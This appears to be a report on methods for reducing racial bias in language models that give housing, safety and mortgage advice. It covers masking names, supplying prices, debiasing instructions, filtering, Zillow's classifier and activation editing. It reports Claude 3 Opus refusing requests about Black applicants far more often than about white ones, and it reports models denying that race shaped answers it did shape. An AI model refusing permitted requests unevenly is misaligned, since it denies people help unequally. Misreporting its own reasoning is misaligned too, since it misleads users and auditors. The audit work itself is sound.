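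Leaving out a neighbourhood's name can remove the bias that the name brings out, but it can also remove the accuracy. When Nguyen and Lin gave models coordinates instead of names, most models rated every neighbourhood about the same. Supplying both didn't help, because the models then ranked the neighbourhoods almost exactly as they had from the name alone.

GPT-4o's ratings lost less of their variation when neighbourhood names were hidden. With coordinates alone, its Los Angeles ratings had a standard deviation of 0.91 points, compared with 1.41 with names, and most of the gap between crime-matched neighbourhoods disappeared. Hiding names could be worthwhile for a model like this if the remaining differences in its ratings follow crime closely.

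Deleting a user's stated race from a request keeps that statement from changing the answer. But the user then gets the model's default answer, which Liu and colleagues found resembled its answers to white users. Hints of race, such as a name, a dialect or a mention of a church, are harder to delete because they may appear anywhere in the conversation.

A more thorough method weakens the link between race and every input that correlates with it. The *Online Appendix to Generative AI and Price Discrimination in the Housing Market* describes a price model whose developers adjusted inputs such as school ratings so that they correlated less with whether an area was mostly white, then trained the model to make errors of similar size in both kinds of area. For comparable houses, prices set by people were about 16% lower outside mostly white areas, while the model's estimates were about 4% lower.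 In a separate regression, GPT-4o reduced the gap from about 20% to 13%.

The gain in fairness came with much lower estimates in mostly white areas. The fairer model's estimates there were about 48% below the prices people had set, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. Sellers in those areas who trusted the fairer model would ask for roughly half as much as they otherwise would.

### Supplying facts

A developer can keep a neighbourhood's name in the prompt and add the facts that should decide the answer. Nguyen and Lin tried this with GPT-4o-mini. They gave the model each neighbourhood's true crime percentile within its city, asked for the safety rating again, and checked whether the name still lowered the rating more in neighbourhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents.

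In Chicago, the correlation between the name's effect and the Black share of residents weakened from −0.50 to −0.33, but in Los Angeles, the correlation with the Hispanic share strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68. Even after the researchers controlled for the crime figure the model had just received, the Los Angeles ratings still fell as the Hispanic share rose.

So the percentile didn't remove the bias, but these figures don't show that it made the bias worse in Los Angeles. Like the correlations in Samad and colleagues' audit, they measure how consistent an effect is, not how large. Suppose three neighbourhoods are 10%, 50% and 90% Hispanic, and their names change their ratings by 0, −2 and −1.5 points. The correlation is −0.5. If the model then gets the crime figures and the changes shrink to 0, −0.1 and −0.2, the correlation strengthens to −1 even though the penalty has nearly vanished.

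Another experiment had much more success with a number. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 for advice about people with 40 names associated with Black or white men and women. The 168,000 answers covered purchases, salaries, elections, chess and sport, with three levels of detail. When the user wanted to buy a house from a named person, the prompts supplied:

- no details of the house
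- its size, age, number of rooms and location in Austin, Texas
- those details plus an online price estimate of $500,000

With no details about the house, GPT-4 suggested similar opening offers to Black and white sellers. Adding a description created a racial gap, and adding a price estimate then almost eliminated it. Some answers to the detailed prompts included the assumption that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with a higher price per square foot. The description seems to have given the model more to attach a stereotype to without establishing the house's value. Descriptions shrank the racial gaps for bicycles and cars, so extra detail isn't always harmful.

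The price estimate probably worked because it was in dollars, like the offer, so the model only had to adjust it. With a crime percentile, the model still has to decide what score out of 10 it implies, and the neighbourhood's name can influence that decision. A developer could convert the percentile into a score from 1 to 10, but then the model would have little to do except repeat it. Any bias in the supplied number would also carry over into the model's answer. If buyers pay less for houses in Black neighbourhoods, offers that stick closely to market prices won't vary with the seller's name but will still undervalue those houses.

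### Telling the model to be unbiased

A short instruction worked surprisingly well in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 1,000 real loan applications and gave each one three different credit scores, testing each version with a Black applicant and a white one. GPT-4 Turbo decided whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The researchers repeated the test with an instruction to "use no bias", and also tried telling the model to comply with fair-lending law.

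| Instruction | Black–white approval gap | Black–white interest gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |
| Use no bias | About 0 | 0.14 percentage points |
| Comply with fair-lending law | About 2.6 percentage points | About 0.25 percentage points |

The plain "no bias" instruction eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by about 60%. Rates fell by 0.11 points for white applicants and 0.32 for Black applicants, so the gap didn't narrow at white applicants' expense. But the instruction had no significant effect on a smaller bias against 70-year-olds, so a developer can't assume that it works for every group.

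Samad and colleagues tried a different kind of instruction in their housing audit. They gave the model the buyer's race and preferences, then told it to infer two to four likely priorities, rank them and use them to choose ZIP codes. Writing out priorities might keep a model focused on what the buyer needs, but it also requires the model to guess what a Black or Hispanic buyer wants, and that guess could easily rely on a stereotype.

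Overall, the number of significant correlations towards the buyer's own group barely changed, from 17 with stated preferences alone to 16 with inferred priorities, while the number away from the buyer's group fell from eight to four. The results varied by group and city. For Black buyers, Claude's correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.45 in Chicago but rose from 0.38 to 0.45 in New York. For Hispanic buyers, the only significant correlation in Chicago disappeared, while a new one appeared in Los Angeles.

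Hispanic buyers in New York were steered towards Hispanic areas at baseline and away from them with the prompt. Samad and colleagues also report this reversal as an effect of the prompt, but it had already appeared when buyers stated their preferences, so the instruction to infer priorities didn't cause it.

In Houston, with inferred priorities, no model significantly steered Black buyers towards or away from Black areas, but some models significantly favoured mostly white areas for Black and Hispanic buyers. This remedy would have passed an audit that checked only for steering towards a buyer's own group.

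### Why loans may be easier to correct than places

A mortgage application contains the figures that should decide it, such as the credit score and debt-to-income ratio. Race shouldn't affect the decision, so "use no bias" has a fairly clear meaning. The model should give the answer it would give if the application didn't mention race.

When a model rates a neighbourhood's safety, an instruction to be unbiased could mean rating every area alike, following recorded crime, or adjusting the crime figures for uneven policing. Even if the model used crime figures, it would have to separate their influence from that of stereotypes in its ratings. To recommend a neighbourhood, it would also have to infer whether a user who mentioned being Black wanted that to affect the recommendation. Wang and colleagues found that telling models to be unbiased often made them deny real differences between groups.

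Approval is a yes-or-no decision, so a small remaining bias changes the result only in borderline cases. A small bias can show up in the interest rate on any application, and about 40% of the racial gap in rates remained. Safety and appeal ratings also vary by degree, so the interest rate may be the better guide to how much an instruction could reduce bias in them.

A remedy that works in a short test can also fail in a more realistic one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding details such as a company's culture to hiring prompts brought back race and gender bias of up to 12% in models that had seemed fair in simpler tests. Developers should therefore test an instruction inside the finished product, alongside the listings, stored memories and long conversations the model will process there.

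### Filtering before the model ranks

A housing service can limit the model's choices by checking a renter's requirements in ordinary code. In one version of Lo's study, code removed the 80 homes that failed a requirement, and gpt-5.6-luna chose from the 40 that remained. The share of recommendations that broke a requirement fell from 1.8% to zero, which the filter guaranteed. Asking the model to check every requirement itself reduced the share only to 1.6%.

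Filtering improved the model's choice among suitable homes much less. Without filtering, 39.0% of its picks were worse than another suitable home on the list, compared with 34.8% with filtering. A pick counted as worse if the other home was at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms and better on at least one.

A filter can't steer by race if its code never reads the user's race, but the model can still do so when it ranks the options that pass the filter. Lo found no significant effect of names with or without the filter, so the study can't show whether filtering reduces steering.

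Lo recommends that code also do the ranking whenever the user gives an exact rule, such as the lowest rent. When gpt-5.6-luna had such a rule and 80 suitable homes, it included the cheapest one in only 53.5% of its answers. A sort by rent would always find it, and the user's race couldn't affect the order. But code can't sort homes by "a strong sense of community", and vague wishes like this gave models the most room to steer in Samad and colleagues' audit.

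### Flagging risky text

Listing sites can also check requests and answers for discriminatory language. Bagalkotkar, Karmakar and colleagues (2024), in *FairHome*, describe a classifier that Zillow built for this purpose. They trained it on a collection of about 75,000 examples that people and language models had labelled as compliant or non-compliant with fair-housing and fair-lending rules. On 100 test queries, it had a precision of 1.0, meaning that everything it flagged was a violation, and a recall of 0.84, meaning that it caught 84% of the violations. The usual combined score is:

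F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.84 ÷ 1.84 = 0.91

A list of banned phrases also had perfect precision but caught only 30% of violations. GPT-4 caught 38% without examples to learn from and 60% with them.

One hundred queries is a small test. The recall scores suggest that about 50 of them were violations. If so, the classifier missed eight, and its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. The perfect precision may not hold in ordinary use, where violations are much rarer. Even with no false alarms among 50 acceptable queries, the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 6%. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 real requests were violations, the classifier would raise 594 false alarms alongside 84 correct flags.

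The labelling guidelines also generally allow requests for amenities or home designs with an ethnic character, but treat any racial preference about a neighbourhood's residents as non-compliant. Bagalkotkar and colleagues give a chatbot's suggestions of areas preferred by Black families in Seattle as an example of steering risk, even though the user had asked for them. A company may have good legal reasons for this rule, but the rule conflicts with the view that users should be able to get answers that take their race into account.

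Steering can also happen without risky language. If a chatbot gives a Black buyer five ZIP codes on Chicago's South Side and a white buyer five on the North Side, and justifies both lists with good schools, neither answer contains anything to flag. The discrimination is visible only when the two answers are compared, so a service that uses a classifier to check one answer at a time still needs paired tests.

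### Zillow's safeguards and the cost of refusal

Zillow uses the classifier as one of several safeguards in its ChatGPT app. The company says the app gives ChatGPT fair-housing guidance with every request, checks what ChatGPT sends to it, and removes neighbourhood descriptions that the classifier flags. It says staff also run test queries, including some multi-turn conversations likely to produce a violation. Zillow gives no error rates and acknowledges that the safeguards could miss something. The checks work only when ChatGPT uses the app, so they may miss steering in neighbourhoods that ChatGPT has already suggested from memory.

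When a request breaks the rules, ChatGPT is supposed to explain the problem and suggest another wording. That is better than only refusing, but someone who wants to know which areas are mostly Hispanic still doesn't get the answer. The answer is in census tables, so the refusal mainly hurts people who don't know where to look. It may also prevent a Black family from finding out where their children would have Black classmates.

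A model may also refuse requests about some groups more often than others. In the mortgage audit, Claude 3 Opus answered 99.6% of requests about white applicants but only 74.3% of those about Black applicants, even after as many as ten attempts. The reason it typically gave for refusing was that the request included race, though the requests about white applicants did too. A housing chatbot that behaved like this would be treating groups unequally, even if the refusals were meant as a precaution. Lo found no refusals in any version of the renters' requests, but none of those requests stated a race.

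A service could answer and tell the user that race had affected the list. It shouldn't rely on the model to say so, because Kantharuban and colleagues found that models usually denied using race when users had only hinted at it. The service could instead run the request with and without the user's race and show both lists. As in any paired test, it would need to repeat each version several times, and it would also have to find and remove hints of the user's race from the version without it.

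### Editing the model's internal representation of race

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can compare the activations for Black and white names in otherwise identical prompts and treat the average difference as a direction that represents race. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) defines activation editing as changing the activations along such a direction while the model runs, without retraining it.

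The simplest edit subtracts a fixed amount:

h′ = h − αv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the direction and α for the strength of the edit. Suppose h is (3, 4), where the first number represents race, so v is (1, 0). Subtracting v with a strength of 2 gives (1, 4). Another edit erases race completely, giving (0, 4), and a third sets it to the same chosen value for everyone, perhaps giving (1.5, 4). In real models, h has thousands of numbers, and no single one represents race.

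*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) provides evidence that such a direction can affect decisions. A direction computed from the difference between Black and white names could turn a model's approvals into denials. Directions computed from two sets of white names, or two sets of Black names, were much less effective. The direction therefore seems to carry information related to race, not just the quirks of particular names, so an edit could target that information.

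The direction in a model's activations that represents a social bias may be difficult to find. In *CogBias* (2026), subtracting bias directions reduced several kinds of biased behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. But simple classifiers applied to the models' activations detected social biases less reliably than other biases, and the results differed between the two models.

It isn't clear that developers should remove information about race from models. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that making models more aware of race reduced their implicit bias. The researchers took the activations for "black" and "white" from a phrase that was plainly about race and inserted them into word-association prompts, where the words could also mean colours. This worked best in the model's early layers. One explanation is that models learn to avoid racial stereotypes but do so only when they recognise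 that a question is about race. If so, erasing information about race could remove this safeguard along with the bias.

These experiments mostly concern hiring, approvals and word associations, and it is unclear whether similar edits would improve judgements of place. Places are harder because race correlates with facts the model needs. In Chicago, the Black share of residents has a correlation of 0.75 with violent crime, so an edit that removed everything linearly related to that share would also remove 56% (0.75²) of the variation in violent crime. It might also leave the model unable to identify which neighbourhoods have a Black majority. Only the company that runs a closed model such as ChatGPT can edit its activations, so planners and listing sites would have to use open models to make these edits.

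### When the aims conflict

Even a developer with complete control over a model would have to decide what it should do when groups really differ in where they go. Three reasonable aims are accuracy for each group, equal treatment of users who differ only in race, and respect for users' stated wishes about whether their race should count.

Suppose that 30% of Black residents and 10% of white residents visit the diner on Tamsin Street in a month, and that there are equal numbers of each. A chatbot estimates how likely each user is to go there and recommends the diner when the estimate is high. It knows the users' race and nothing else that would help. Some users want their race to count and others want it left out. The chatbot could follow any of these rules:

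| Rule | Black user, race to count | Black user, race left out | White user, race to count | White user, race left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate for everyone | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The rate for the user's group | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| The user's choice | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

A single estimate for everyone treats users equally, but it is 10 points too low for Black users and 10 points too high for white users. It also leaves race out for users who wanted it considered. Estimates based on each group's rate are accurate on average for both groups, but users who differ only in race get different answers, including those who asked the chatbot to leave race out.

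Letting users choose whether the model considers their race respects all four requests. But a Black user and a white user who both write "take my race into account" still get different answers. If half of each group opts out, and they visit the diner as often as the rest of their group, the average estimates are 25% for Black users and 15% for white users, each 5 points from the group's actual rate. No other rule would meet all the aims either, because equal treatment requires the same average for both groups when their actual rates differ.

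Salinas and colleagues argue that differences in treatment, even justified ones, should result from a deliberate decision that weighs benefits such as satisfying users' preferences against harms such as stigma and paternalism. If a developer never makes that decision, any differences will depend on what the model learned in training.

The conflict can shrink if the chatbot learns something more useful than race. Suppose only distance affects whether people visit the diner, and 35% of those who live nearby visit, compared with 5% of those who live farther away. If five in six Black residents live nearby and only one in six white residents do, 30% of Black residents and 10% of white residents still visit. A chatbot that asks where the user lives can give accurate estimates, and a Black user and a white user at the same address get the same answer. Asking about distance won't help, however,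 if Black and white neighbours differ in how much they like the food, or if a user wants to eat where other customers are Black.
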